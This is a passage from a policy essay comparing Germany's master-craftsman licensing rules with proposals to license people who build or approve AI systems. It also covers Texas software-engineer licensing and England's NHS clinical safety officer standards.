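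Making the sceptics' case, Rostam-Afschar argued that employees without a master's certificate already do most craft work, and that a master rarely inspects a repaired pipe or a tiled bathroom afterwards. He saw no reason why an employed tiler should work less carefully after becoming self-employed, with a reputation to build. He also argued that guarantees, brand names and rating websites could protect customers at a lower cost.

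This argument is good for bathrooms but much weaker for a house's wiring, because reputation depends on customers noticing bad work, and bad wiring is harder to notice. Rostam-Afschar seems to have recognized this difference. He thought hairdressers might need no regulation, but suggested that electricians could renew a certification every year rather than rely on a one-time certificate.

Some of the people who study the reform have ties to interested parties. Federal and state economics ministries and the craft organisations provide a considerable part of the Göttingen institute's money, according to its annual report, ifh Göttingen's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026). The president of the Oldenburg chamber of crafts chairs the association that runs the institute. These ties are a reason to read the institute's 2019 recommendation with some care. But Fredriksen and colleagues also worked there,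 and their conclusion can't have pleased the chambers. Rostam-Afschar's study received funding from the European Commission, which had its own interest in opening up national professions.

### The twelve trades that came back

In February 2020, Germany restored the master requirement in twelve trades. If removing it caused the changes after 2004, those changes should now reverse in these trades.

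The earlier effects have so far reversed, at least for the outcomes that are easy to count (Runst and Thomä, 2024, *Deregulierung, Re-Regulierung*). The number of new businesses in the twelve trades fell significantly and more people passed the master's examination, according to *The impact of regulation in the German crafts sector, a first look*, a summary from the Thünen Institute, the federal research institute where Runst works. The evidence for more apprentices is still weak.

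Runst and Thomä call these first results, and their caution is justified. The pandemic began within weeks of the change. The government had also announced its plans in 2019, so some founders may have hurried to register before the requirement returned, which would make new registrations in the following years misleadingly low. Existing firms could carry on without a master, so the mix of firms changes only as old ones close. Handwerk BW's *Betriebsstatistik zum 30.06.2024* (2024), the crafts association's count for Baden-Württemberg, shows this happening. The state had 91,167 firms in licensed trades in mid-2024, 685 fewer than at the start of the year, and most of the decline came from trades that regained the requirement in 2020.

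The 2020 law provides for an official evaluation of whether the restored trades have helped to protect life and health, cultural heritage, and training. Protection of life and health will be hard to show for turners and wooden toy makers. Their association still listed the evaluation as a lobbying matter in July 2026, and its entry in the Lobbyregister, *Evaluierung 4.Gesetz zur Änderung der HwO* (2025), mentions no results.

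### Electricians were only the comparison group

Neither reform removed the master requirement for electricians or chimney sweeps. Lergetporer and colleagues include electrical technicians only in the comparison group, whose pay they use to estimate what would have happened without the reform. Their study therefore measures the effects of letting anyone open a tiling firm, but provides no direct evidence on doing the same for electrical firms.

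The results for tilers can't be applied directly to electricians. Hidden and dangerous mistakes are more common in wiring than in tiling, so the requirement may achieve more for electricians. But the installer register, the standards and the test before handover would remain if the master's certificate were abolished. Tilers never had those safeguards, so losing the requirement could have hurt their work more. The studies of the 2004 reform don't show which effect is larger.

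A small part of the reform, the route for experienced journeymen, did apply to electricians. Lergetporer and colleagues found that this route had no effect on the number of firms in the licensed trades, though ifh Göttingen's review found that it encouraged some people to start one. In principle, a researcher could compare the work of electrical firms under such journeymen with that of firms under masters. But the grid operators make these journeymen pass a separate examination, so both groups would have proved their competence. The comparison could show whether the master's certificate is better than the alternative, but not what happens without any check.

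In 2013, a reform gave owners the right to choose who sweeps their chimney. Comparing carbon monoxide poisonings before and after that date would be a poor test of the reform's effect on safety, because the change came into force nationwide at once and left no district under the old rules for comparison. It would also test the end of the monopoly rather than the master requirement, since the new competitors need a master too.

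### Counting deaths and fires

The danger criterion is meant to prevent deaths and injuries, which are harder to link to the master requirement than pay or start-ups are.

The usual accident statistics mix too many causes. Deaths from electric shock include people who climb onto railway wagons and touch the overhead line, and people who open an appliance without unplugging it. A fire that investigators attribute to electricity may have started in a tumble dryer or a scooter battery that no electrician touched. Carbon monoxide kills people in house fires and around charcoal grills as well as near faulty boilers. To assess the work of electrical firms, a researcher would need to know for each accident whether the wiring was at fault, who installed it and when.

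Few accidents would remain after that sorting, and small numbers make real changes hard to see. Suppose a country with 40 deaths a year from electricity drops its licence for electricians, and the true rate then rises by 10 percent, to 44. Chance alone moves a yearly count of 40 up or down by about 6, which is roughly the square root of 40, so nobody would notice the increase. After ten years there would be 440 deaths, against 400 in the decade before. The typical random error in that comparison is

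√(440 + 400) ≈ 29,

and the extra 40 deaths are only 1.4 times as large. Statisticians usually want a ratio of about 2 before they rule out chance. Forty people would have died and a competent study could still report no significant effect.

In practice the change would be even harder to detect. Wiring lasts for decades, so in the first years most people would still live with installations from before the reform. Protective devices would also be improving. German standards have required residual-current devices for most new household sockets since the late 2000s, and because these protect people from some mistakes by both masters and amateurs, a fall in deaths since then is weak evidence of who did the wiring.

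Comparisons between countries have the same problem. England has no equivalent of the master's certificate for electricians, but it differs from Germany in other ways that could affect accident rates. British plugs contain a fuse, and British sockets have shutters over the live contacts. England's building rules require a registered installer to certify certain household work, or an inspector to check it. The houses also differ in age, and doctors may record deaths differently. A difference in electrocutions per head, in either direction, could therefore be due to the master requirement, the standards or the sockets. A study would need many countries that differ in their licensing and in little else, and these don't exist.

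Rostam-Afschar cites one international comparison, in which Djankov and colleagues (2002) found that countries with stricter rules on starting a business do not have better products but do have more corruption. That comparison concerns the general hurdles to opening a company, which can be high in a country with no examination for electricians and low in a country that requires one.

Comparing American states is more promising, because some license electricians statewide and others leave the matter to cities and counties, while most use some edition of the same national wiring code. Writers on licensing often cite a 1981 article by Sidney Carroll and Robert Gaston for the finding that states with stricter rules had fewer electricians per head, and that places with fewer electricians had more accidental electrocutions. This is probably because people who can't find or afford an electrician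 do the job themselves. The correlation is weak evidence, since states with few electricians also differ in income, housing and the share of people living on farms. But the mechanism is plausible, and it means that a licence can improve the work of professionals and still leave the public less safe. A 2014 article by Morris Kleiner and Kyoung Won Park deals with American electricians' pay and safety at work, so it bears less directly on a rule meant to protect tenants and guests.

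Licensing can save lives in some occupations. Research mentioned by Lergetporer and colleagues found that licensing American midwives in the early twentieth century reduced deaths among mothers and infants. The effect was large enough to measure because deaths in childbirth were common and a midwife's skill could decide the outcome within hours. Neither is true of modern electrical installations, where an error may not hurt anyone without a second fault and some bad luck.

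So the case for requiring a master electrician rests mainly on reasoning about hidden danger, which the studies of the two reforms neither confirm nor refute. People who want a similar rule for AI can fairly use that reasoning, but they can't cite a figure for the number of lives the German rule saves.

They could, however, plan to get one. Rostam-Afschar proposed changing the rules in a few randomly chosen districts and leaving similar districts alone. A government that introduced qualified sign-off for the switching software could randomly choose twenty of the forty grid companies to start a year before the rest. Blackouts and injuries, like electrocutions, would be too rare to compare. But the interlock records every dangerous recommendation it rejects, and these might be frequent enough to show within a year whether the companies with a signer were running safer software. Germany never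 did anything like this for its electricians, and it would be difficult to start after seventy years of the Crafts Code.

### What the requirement costs

The direct cost of the certificate is easier to estimate than its benefit. Lergetporer and colleagues put the examination costs at between 2,000 and 10,000 euros. Suppose an electrician pays 10,000 euros, gives up 35,000 euros in wages for a full-time course, and then runs a firm for 25 years. Working alone for 1,500 hours a year, the electrician would have to recover 45,000 euros over 37,500 hours, or 1.20 euros an hour. A master with eight fitters who each work the same hours could spread the cost over 300,000 hours, or 15 cents an hour. Customers would hardly notice either amount on a bill.

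The larger loss falls on people whom the requirement keeps from opening a firm. The wave of start-ups after 2004 shows how many such people there had been in the released trades, and they were disproportionately people with few other chances to become self-employed. Customers lose the choice of hiring them. Existing workers seem to gain a little, since the change in pay after the requirement was removed implies that it had kept employees' earnings in those trades about 2 to 4 percent higher. The gain could be larger or smaller for electricians.

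Rostam-Afschar doubts that the master requirement keeps many people out of the trades that still have it, and he concludes that further deregulation would probably not produce many more firms. Even before the reform, these trades had a larger share of self-employed workers than the released trades did, as the table of self-employment rates shows. But his conclusion doesn't quite follow, because some trades suit small independent firms better than others. A trade in which 16 percent of workers are self-employed under a strict rule might have 20 percent without it.

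Germany is also short of craft workers. According to KOFA (2026), a centre that studies the supply of skilled labour, 59 of the 115 craft occupations had shortages in 2025, and in 35 the shortage had lasted for at least ten years. The master requirement is at most an indirect cause, since journeymen can already wire houses as employees. If the law let every journeyman open a firm, many of the new firms would consist of one electrician who had left another firm, and the country would have the same number of electricians as before.

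That is roughly what happened after 2004. The number of firms tripled while the number of employees stayed flat or fell, and in the long run the trades released from the requirement trained fewer apprentices than they otherwise would have. Rostam-Afschar expected the one-person firms to grow and hire, but Lergetporer and colleagues, with data up to 2014, found that they mostly hadn't. Dropping the requirement for electricians could therefore make the shortage worse in ten years if small new firms trained as few apprentices as the new tiling firms did.

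The requirement does take up some scarce labour, because every electrician on a full-time master's course is away from building sites for a year and spends part of it on subjects unrelated to safety. A shorter examination limited to safety would free some of that time. It would also fit the danger criterion better, since a household that has to wait months for an electrician may ask a handy neighbour to connect a new cooker.

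## Proposals to license people who build or approve AI

People who want licences for AI work usually compare it with medicine, law or civil engineering rather than the skilled trades. But like the drafters of the Crafts Code, they have to choose whether to license everyone who does the work or only the few who direct or approve it.

### The AI Architect

*Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) proposes a new profession whose members, provisionally called AI Architects, would sign off certain AI systems. A regulator created by law would decide what education they need and which tasks to reserve for them. Most programmers and data scientists would not need a licence.

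To see where the law already requires this kind of personal responsibility, they reviewed Ireland's 229 regulated professions and found 69 whose members must carry professional indemnity insurance, which compensates people for a professional's mistakes. Members of all 69 can damage someone's health, safety or rights. AI developers can too, but no such rule covers them. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because the 69 include estate agents and tax advisers. Ireland evidently requires insurance where clients can lose money as well as where people can die, which is a much looser test than the German danger criterion.

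The architect would have duties at set points from early development to deployment, such as making sure somebody has properly examined the training data. The architect would also oversee substantial changes to the system or its surroundings and explain the system's decisions to the people affected. NiFhaolain and colleagues don't want to leave those explanations to the company, which may have reasons to mislead.

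The vendor of the switching software used in the forty control rooms would need an architect during development, and each grid company would need one for deployment. A grid company's architect might notice that the vendor had never tested the software on a mountain network like the company's. A single misjudgment would be less likely to affect all forty control rooms, unless the companies all hired the same architect.

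An architect who failed could face disciplinary action by the regulatory body, which might end with a court striking the architect off the register. Injured people could also sue for negligence, and the architect's insurer might cover the claim. In both cases the architect would have to justify the decision to other experts. Professional duties would take priority over the employer's wishes, as they do for in-house solicitors, and the law would protect an architect from dismissal for fulfilling those duties.

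NiFhaolain and colleagues would start with government contracts and extend the requirement later. They also suggest comparing AI projects with and without an architect to see which lead to more human rights breaches. But if careful companies hired architects first, the comparison would overstate how much architects help. The master's certificate may likewise seem more effective than it is because careful tilers are more likely to earn one.

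### A licence for everyone who builds AI

Sharma (2023) proposed licensing AI engineers in *Setting a Higher Bar* and developed the idea in a 2025 law review article. Under the proposal, anyone who builds commercial AI products in the United States would need a licence.

Sharma's main example is the AI tools rushed out for COVID-19. Developers produced hundreds within months, and hospitals used some that had taken less than four weeks to build and test. Researchers who later reviewed 62 models for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course found none fit for clinical use. Sharma blames basic errors in training and testing, and thinks engineers would have been more careful if they could have lost their livelihood over such errors.

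A federal board of engineers and lay members would grant the licences and define the profession. Training a model for sale would count as AI engineering, but the board would have to decide whether compiling the data or testing the model also counts. Academic research and open-source work could stay outside the scheme, because the engineers who do it don't offer a product to the public.

Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer to a professional tribunal, which could fine the engineer, order more training, or suspend or revoke the licence. People harmed by the product could also sue the engineer for malpractice, even if they were never the engineer's customers. For example, a repair crew injured by the switching software could sue, although only the grid company had a contract with the vendor.

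The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) wants people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI to meet the standards for licensed professional engineers, but only where the AI directly affects public safety. These people would have to take as much care over an upgrade as over the first launch.

American states grant these engineering licences, usually after an accredited degree, two examinations and four years of experience. NSPE represents engineers who already hold a licence, so its members would benefit if the law directed AI work to them. Its position statement doesn't specify what an AI developer would have to study or which examination would test it.

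In a response to the White House budget office, NSPE asked for a narrower measure, in which an outside party would verify an AI system, with a professional engineer in charge of evaluating the risks. This resembles the district chimney sweep's role more than the master electrician's, since the engineer would not work for the vendor. But unless the state chose the outside party, the vendor could still choose a lenient one.

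### Britain's register of IT professionals

BCS, the British professional body for information technology, keeps a public register, but people can work in IT without being on it. Its president complained in June 2024, according to UKAuthority, that BCS could remove members for misconduct but could not stop them from practising. He wanted the government to turn chartered status, a professional qualification, into a regularly renewed licence to practise in fields such as AI. He was speaking during the inquiry into the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the prosecution of hundreds of innocent branch managers.

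BCS's *Trustworthy Technology* (2025) proposes making registration a condition for technology jobs in government and for winning government technology contracts, beginning with lead and senior staff. Registered professionals would have to pass an independent assessment, keep up their training and follow a code of conduct. BCS's *Advancing standards, skills and careers across the AI community* sets out the longer-term aim of registering everyone in a high-stakes AI role, including those in private companies that run critical infrastructure.

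In a YouGov poll of 2,202 British adults for BCS in August 2025, 82 percent agreed that people in AI roles with a high impact on others should hold chartered or registered status. BCS calls the support for registration "irrefutable", but people can easily agree with a safeguard when no price is mentioned. BCS also runs the register it wants the government to use. The poll is good evidence that registration would be popular, but it is not evidence about whether registered people build safer systems.

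| Licence holder | Act that needs the licence | Who grants it | What can follow from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Architect | Signing off certain AI systems in development and deployment | A new statutory body | Removal from the register by a court; negligence claims |
| Licensed AI engineer | Building commercial AI products | A new federal board | Fine, suspension or loss of the licence; malpractice claims |
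| Professional engineer | Designing, developing, deploying or overseeing AI that directly affects public safety | State engineering boards, if the present system applies | Fine or loss of the licence; legal liability |
| Registered IT professional | Public-sector technology work at first, then any high-stakes AI role | BCS | Removal from the register, and with it the right to do such work |

### The closest match to the German rule

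The AI Architect comes closest to the master requirement, because one qualified person would answer for work that many unlicensed people do. Sharma's licence is much further from it and would be like requiring every electrician to be a master, although Sharma would let the board create lesser licences or exempt some tasks later.

The match is still imperfect, because a technical manager directs the firm's work every day, while an architect would step in at set points. The German licence also belongs to the firm, which must replace a departing master without delay. But a vendor whose architect left after the last signature could presumably keep selling the approved version for years.

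BCS's plan for government contracts would partly reproduce this link to the firm, because a supplier without registered senior staff could not win the contract. To copy the German rule, a law could combine the two proposals by letting a company sell AI for critical systems only while a named architect directed its development. But BCS ultimately wants to register everyone in a high-stakes AI role, whereas the German rule leaves employed journeymen unlicensed.

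### Licensing the company or approving the system

In 2023 the debate in Washington was mostly about companies and their most capable models. That July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which discussed requiring companies to get a licence before releasing such a model, or even before training one. They also proposed safety standards and a duty to report to the government. Their plan gave individual engineers almost no role.

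*Certified Safe* (2024) turned the idea into a detailed procedure based on the way the US aviation regulator approves aircraft types. A company that planned to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power would first need permission. During training, the company and the regulator would draw up a list of requirements and plan an experiment to test each one. The company could release the model only after passing these tests, and only under conditions set by the regulator.

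A threshold based on computing power makes it easy to find the companies that train the largest models. But a small, specialised model for switching power lines would probably fall below it and could still black out a town. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that the threshold may be a poor filter for the opposite reason, that harmless models can exceed it. It also warns that a company could use an unapproved model internally without the regulator noticing.

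Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, would instead issue a certificate for each use of a system in a particular place. The system would receive five scores from 0 to 100, for risk (R), alignment with human goals and rules (A), effects on third parties (E), human control (C) and auditability (T). In its simplest form, with one threshold τ for all five, the rule is:

approve if min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ

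Suppose the threshold is 75 and the switching software scores 90, 88, 85, 60 and 92. The authority refuses the certificate because the control score is only 60, however good the other scores are. For safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's margin of error must also reach the threshold, so a control score of 78, give or take 5, would fail too.

Saparning defines risk as the expected probability and severity of harm, so a more dangerous system would get a higher score and pass more easily. The rule makes sense only if the scale is reversed, so that the safest system scores 100. The scale for effects on third parties needs the same reversal. The scores would come from standardised tests, and somebody would first have to write those tests for switching software.

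Certifying each use has an advantage over approving a product once for everybody. Each of the forty grid companies would need its own certificate, which would expire after a set time, and the authority could withdraw it after an accident or if the system changed beyond its approved scope. Saparning expects insurers to enforce the scheme by refusing to cover uncertified systems. No person would need a licence, but someone would still have to judge the quality of the evidence, so a state that adopted these certificates might need something like an AI Architect anyway.

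### What happened when Texas licensed software engineers

Texas has reserved the title "engineer" for licensed professionals since 1937, which raised the question of how to treat software engineers. In June 1998, its engineering board made it possible to get a licence in software engineering.

In May 2002, a member of the Texas licensing board's advisory committee searched the board's register and found only 44 software engineers with current licences, he reported in *Texas Licensing of Software Engineers*, published in Communications of the ACM. Applicants could skip the examinations if they had at least 12 or 16 years of experience, depending on their degree. Opponents had warned that companies would leave the state, but he knew of no evidence that any had.

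Two professors at Rice University in Houston had a simpler explanation for the calm, writing in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* (Communications of the ACM) that licensing had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". No student had asked them about it in four years, although they had renamed their software engineering course "software construction".

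The magazine belongs to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that became the main opponent of licensing. ACM had worked since 1993 with the IEEE Computer Society, another large association, to establish software engineering as a profession. The two had agreed to help write the first licensing examinations, according to Communications of the ACM. But ACM's council declared licensing premature in May 1999, and ACM withdrew from the joint committee in June 2000. The council feared that the public would take a licence as a promise of consistently reliable software, according to Communications of the ACM, and it thought the field knew too little to make that promise.

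Before withdrawing, the council had reviewed an ACM task force's report on whether licences could at least protect people from dangerous software. The task force's leaders later explained their doubts in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, published in Communications of the ACM. Every applicant had to pass a general engineering examination that included thermodynamics and fluid mechanics, which few programmers study. Updating an examination typically took three years. The examiners had also switched entirely to multiple-choice questions after legal challenges to their marking, and the task force doubted that such questions could test skill with safety-critical software.

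The most damaging finding was that nearly every state exempted engineers who worked for a company from licensing. Almost everyone who wrote safety-critical software did work for a company, so a licensing law would have missed the people it was meant for. Germany has a similar gap for electricians in factories. NSPE's demand for licensing in AI would also achieve little unless the states narrowed their exemptions.

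Texas stopped licensing software engineers on experience alone in 2006. For the next seven years, applicants had to take an examination in another engineering field. A national software engineering examination became available in 2013, after years of work by NSPE, the Texas board and two IEEE organisations.

The Professional Engineer (PE) exam in software engineering attracted 81 candidates in its first five annual sittings. In April 2017, only 15 people took it for the first time, compared with 317 for chemical engineering and 37 for agricultural and biological engineering, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). NCEES, the national council that runs the engineering exams, decided in February 2018 to drop it after a final sitting in April 2019.

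The general examination put some people off. IEEE-USA pointed out that many competent software engineers lacked the background to pass it, and that those who could pass it could take a computer engineering examination instead. An NCEES official gave the more basic reason that few people will take an examination for work that state boards don't regulate.

The 81 candidates are therefore poor evidence against a compulsory licence. In Germany, too, far fewer people took the master's examination in the trades that no longer required it. But the episode suggests that a voluntary licence for AI work would fail. Hadley (2022), in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, drew much the same lesson and thought a compulsory licence for particular roles, products or industries would probably be necessary. Hadley expected licences to help, but less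 than audits before deployment and accountability afterwards. These ratings are informed guesses, since nobody has compared the policies in practice.

### Is there enough settled knowledge to test?

A licensing exam requires agreement on the right answers. The ACM task force found no agreed body of knowledge for safety-critical software, and an IEEE committee that was compiling one for software engineering had left out the specialized skills that such systems require. AI engineering has even less established knowledge to base an exam on, because engineers often can't explain why a trained model gives a particular answer.

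Sharma replies that medicine has standards even though doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work. A profession can prohibit the worst practices long before it agrees on the best ones. This is a good but partial answer. An examiner can already fail a candidate who tests a model on its training data, so a licence could keep out incompetent people today. But the examiner can't say how often switching software may be wrong in a storm, so a licence couldn't yet give competent people a limit to apply, like the one an electrician can calculate for each circuit.

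Malpractice law has the same weakness. Under the standard Sharma favours, a court asks whether other experts accept what the engineer did, and the support of a responsible minority is enough. In a young field with many schools of thought, an engineer could find a respectable defender for almost any choice. Sharma hopes the threat of lawsuits will push the profession to agree on standards, but the threat will be weak until those standards exist.

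By contrast, the ACM task force worried that lawsuits would be too powerful. American courts had refused to hear malpractice claims against software engineers because their profession was not licensed, and licensing would remove that protection. Juries and insurers might then decide what counted as good engineering, and insurance could cost an engineer up to $50,000 a year. Sharma answers that juries would have to defer to expert opinion, and that employers would probably pay the premiums, as hospitals do for doctors.

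### Would a licence protect the companies already in the market?

Sharma admits that many American licences mainly protect the people who hold them. Cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians, and doctors have used their control of licensing boards to limit the number of new doctors. To prevent this, Sharma would give half the seats on the AI board to people from outside the profession, and suggests that a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, could handle enforcement.

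Sharma also argues that licensing companies would be worse for competition than licensing people. If only a few large companies had permission to build AI, engineers would have to work for them. An engineer with a personal licence could leave, start a rival firm and show the licence to investors.

The master's certificate does help its holders in this way. But the wave of new German firms after 2004 showed that the requirement had kept many other people out. A personal licence would also do little for competition among the most capable models, which cost over 100 million dollars to train even in 2024, according to *Certified Safe*. It could matter more for specialised products such as switching software, which a small team might be able to build.

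A strict examination also conflicts with the demand for engineers. The ACM task force predicted that nobody would accept a licence that excluded many people from a field already short of staff. Examiners would therefore test only for minimal competence, which would do little for safety. A licence required only for people who sign off on systems would avoid much of this problem, because the examination could be strict without stopping everyone else from working.

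### Blaming an engineer for the company's decision

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, supported licences for developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. But he warned against blaming individuals for the failures of AI. Large teams build these systems, often no single member understands the whole, and an error can rarely be traced to one person. Looking for unethical engineers can also distract from a company whose business depends on cutting corners.

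NiFhaolain and colleagues agree that companies must remain responsible. They want an architect to be responsible as well, because a company's legal form protects its owners from personal liability and a fine may not affect anyone who took part in the decision.

Sharma's argument relies on the 1981 collapse of two hotel walkways in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The engineer in charge had approved an unsafe design change over the phone and later argued that each engineer was responsible for their own part. A professional committee rejected this defence and held that whoever puts their seal on the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would likewise make the person who gives final approval to an AI product responsible for everything from the choice of data to the last test.

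Holding the signer responsible would prevent everyone on a large team from blaming someone else, but it would be fair only if the signer could refuse to sign. Sharma thinks professional standards would give engineers that power. Just as a hospital can't order doctors to see twice as many patients if their care would become negligent, a company couldn't order an engineer to skip required tests. But the company could look for a less strict engineer, and German firms have found masters willing to lend their names.

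The people who set the budget and the launch date therefore need to face consequences too. In 2024, BCS called for chief executives and directors who make decisions about AI to share the accountability, Futurescot reported. German law can hold the owner of a craft firm responsible alongside the technical manager. A law on AI could similarly make the vendor's directors liable if they refused the signer the time or staff to test the switching software properly.

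## Qualified-person rules already applied to software and AI

Licensing plans for AI engineers are still proposals, but some laws already require a qualified person for software that can hurt people. English hospitals are expected to name a clinician to assess the risks of their digital tools. European makers of medical devices need a compliance expert, and driverless vehicles in Germany need a human supervisor. From December 2027, companies that use high-risk AI in the EU will have to assign competent people to oversee it. The English rule is the closest to qualified sign-off and has the best evidence of what happens in practice.

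### The clinical safety officer

England's National Health Service (NHS) has two safety standards for health IT. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 to the hospitals and other care organisations that use their products. Both require a clinical safety officer. The standards date from 2009, and the current versions from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. They cover AI that influences patient care but have no special rules for it.

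The clinical safety officer must be a senior clinician with a current professional registration, according to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*. Additional training in software safety typically takes 9 to 12 hours, much of it in online modules. By comparison, a German heating installer who wants to add electrical work to the business takes 320 hours of courses.

So the officer is a medical expert with only a little training in software safety. This makes some sense, because many dangerous faults in hospital software look harmless to a programmer. In some English hospitals, staff recorded penicillin allergies as allergies to penicillamine, a different drug listed next to penicillin in an alphabetical menu. Patients then received penicillin, and at least one died. A nurse would see the danger in that menu sooner than a software engineer. By the same reasoning, the signer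 for the switching software should be a grid engineer who has learned about AI rather than an AI specialist.

Suppose a hospital buys software for prescribing medicines. The manufacturer's officer first leads the work on a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, how badly it could hurt a patient, what the manufacturer has done about it and how much risk remains. One entry might be a child receiving an adult dose. The manufacturer then writes a safety case, an argument with evidence that the product is safe enough to release. The hospital's officer uses both documents to reassess the software as the hospital has set it up and with the staff who will use it.

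The manufacturer can give the same safety case to every customer, but each hospital needs its own. *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration*, a 2026 report by England's patient safety investigator, HSSIB, shows why. A hospital had adapted its adult prescribing software for children without properly understanding the new hazards. Over one weekend, a four-year-old girl received five doses of a blood thinner, each ten times the intended amount, and a later scan showed a new bleed in her brain.

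A national testing programme found that hospitals using the same manufacturer's prescribing software differed markedly in how well it caught dangerous prescriptions. The local setup mattered more than the manufacturer's design. If grid-switching software varies in the same way, approving it once at the vendor wouldn't show that it works safely in forty control rooms. The English standards, if applied to the grid, would require an officer at the vendor and one at each grid company, much as NiFhaolain and colleagues propose for their AI Architect.

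### Who decides whether the software goes live

Accounts from NHS England differ on whether the officer signs off the software. In its 2026 consultation, NHS England wrote that officers provide "clinical sign-off that the technology can be used safely in practice". But its specialists told HSSIB that a hospital's officer is accountable for "articulating the risk", and that the hospital's executives then decide whether to go ahead. Other people HSSIB interviewed called the division of responsibility a grey area.

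On the second reading, an officer who thinks the prescribing software is too dangerous can say so in the safety case but can't stop the executives from switching it on. The officer therefore has less power than a German technical manager, who must have the final say on technical questions. There is a decent argument for leaving the decision to the executives, since keeping the old paper charts may also kill patients, and only the executives can weigh that risk against the hospital's other needs. But the officer is then an adviser, and calling the result a clinician's approval would be misleading.

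The officer's influence also depends on when the manufacturer shares its safety documents. Some manufacturers cite confidentiality and refuse to show them before the hospital signs the contract. Once it has signed, the hospital has little leverage to demand them. One person told HSSIB that in choosing a product "the only thing that mattered was the price".

### Most tools have no documented assessment

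For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025, asking which digital tools they used and which had the required safety cases. The 178 organisations that gave at least some figures reported 14,747 tools in use. A product used by ten hospitals counted ten times, because each hospital needs its own assessment.

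| Safety cases on record | Share of tools |
|---|---|
| From both the manufacturer and the organisation using the tool | 17.3% |
| From the manufacturer only | 8.7% |
| From the organisation using the tool only | 4.6% |
| None | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent because not every organisation answered every question. In the typical hospital trust, which runs one or more hospitals, about a quarter of the tools had both safety cases. Thirteen organisations, including a trust with 50 tools, had both for every tool, so full compliance is possible, but sixteen had no assessments.

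Some of the researchers sell clinical safety services, so they gain if hospitals take the standards more seriously. The organisations also reported their own figures and understood the question differently; individual trusts counted between 3 and 1,115 tools. A missing document doesn't prove that nobody assessed the tool, and some of the tools may pose little risk. But several organisations counted only their main clinical systems, which probably made their compliance look better than it was. Even if the true share of fully assessed tools were twice as high, most tools would still lack a required safety case.

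The officers don't have enough time. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, a press release from August 2026, summarises a follow-up by the same researchers. Trusts had on average the equivalent of 1.3 full-time officers, and the regional boards that plan care had 0.4. With the average of 107 tools per trust from the first study, that makes about

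107 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 82 tools per full-time officer.

An officer with 220 working days a year would have less than three days for each tool, including updates. The real figure is probably lower, because most officers do this work alongside another job. At eleven organisations, a senior leader such as the chief nurse held the role. Someone in that position has the authority to challenge the executives but hardly any time to read hazard logs.

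In a 2024 survey by the officers' own council, officers complained of too little capacity and weak support from senior leaders. According to Digital Health's *Digital clinical safety in the UK*, these pressures can lead to "tick-box" compliance. The table above can't show that problem, because Oskrochi and colleagues counted safety cases without judging their quality. They know of some that were barely altered templates and others that one hospital had copied from another. Like the signed attendance list in the Saxon barbershop case, a safety case is much easier to count than to judge from a distance.

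### Nobody enforces the English standards

In England it is unclear which authority enforces the standards, whereas in Germany everyone knows which one is responsible for pursuing an unlicensed electrician, even if it may be slow to do so. HSSIB found that staff at NHS England thought the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, was responsible for compliance. The commission replied that it did not enforce the standards, and that it could ask to see a safety case but lacked the technical skill to assess it. Manufacturers get onto the NHS's list of approved suppliers by declaring that they comply, and the body that runs the list doesn't check their declarations.

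A chamber of crafts can look up a firm in its register within minutes, but some English organisations couldn't answer the freedom of information request because they had no central list of their clinical systems. Without such a list, an inspector couldn't tell which assessments were missing.

The standards are also less binding than Oskrochi and colleagues suggest when they call them legal requirements. NHS England explains that health bodies must only "have regard to" the current versions. Parliament has since created a stronger duty to comply, which took effect in July 2025, and extended it to IT suppliers in February 2026. NHS England expects to use these powers for the revised standards. It will need to publish them soon because, according to HSSIB, the current ones lose their legal basis after July 2027.

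None of this shows whether a safety officer prevents harm, because the survey counted documents and did not compare patients' injuries. England could find out more easily than Germany can for electricians, because the national testing programme already measures how many dangerous prescriptions each hospital's software catches. Researchers could check whether hospitals with a proper safety case do better in the test, although well-run hospitals may be more likely both to have a proper safety case and to do well in the test.

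### What may change for the safety officer

NHS England held eleven focus groups between January and July 2025. All of them wanted the standards to stay mandatory, and many participants wanted stricter rules for riskier products. NHS England then ran a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. It asked whether to keep the clinical safety officer, what the minimum qualification should be, whether experienced people who are not registered clinicians should be able to do the job, and whether NHS England's guidance should cover AI.

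Admitting people who aren't clinicians would ease the shortage and bring in engineers who understand the software better. It would also weaken one of the few sanctions for signing a careless safety case. A doctor who does so can in principle lose the right to practise medicine, while an engineer without a professional licence faces no comparable penalty. One option in the consultation is that NHS England could admit non-clinicians if a registered clinician supervises them.

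The survey paper recommends that the Care Quality Commission enforce the standards and that officers have graded levels of training. Enforcement without more officers could easily backfire. A hospital that has to produce a hundred missing safety cases by a deadline, with one officer who also works on a ward, will probably produce a hundred edited templates. For prescribing software, HSSIB recommended that the commission include compliance in its new assessment frameworks. It also called for expert-led external checks, which would bring the system a little closer to that of the district chimney sweep.

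### The compliance person at a medical device company

Software sold for diagnosing or treating patients, such as an AI system for finding tumours in X-rays, usually counts as a medical device in the EU. Article 15 of the 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires every manufacturer to have a person responsible for regulatory compliance.

This person needs a degree in law, medicine, pharmacy, engineering or another relevant science, plus a year's experience in regulatory affairs or quality management for medical devices. Four years of such experience are enough without a degree. There is no examination, so a lawyer who can't read code may hold the post at a company that sells only software.

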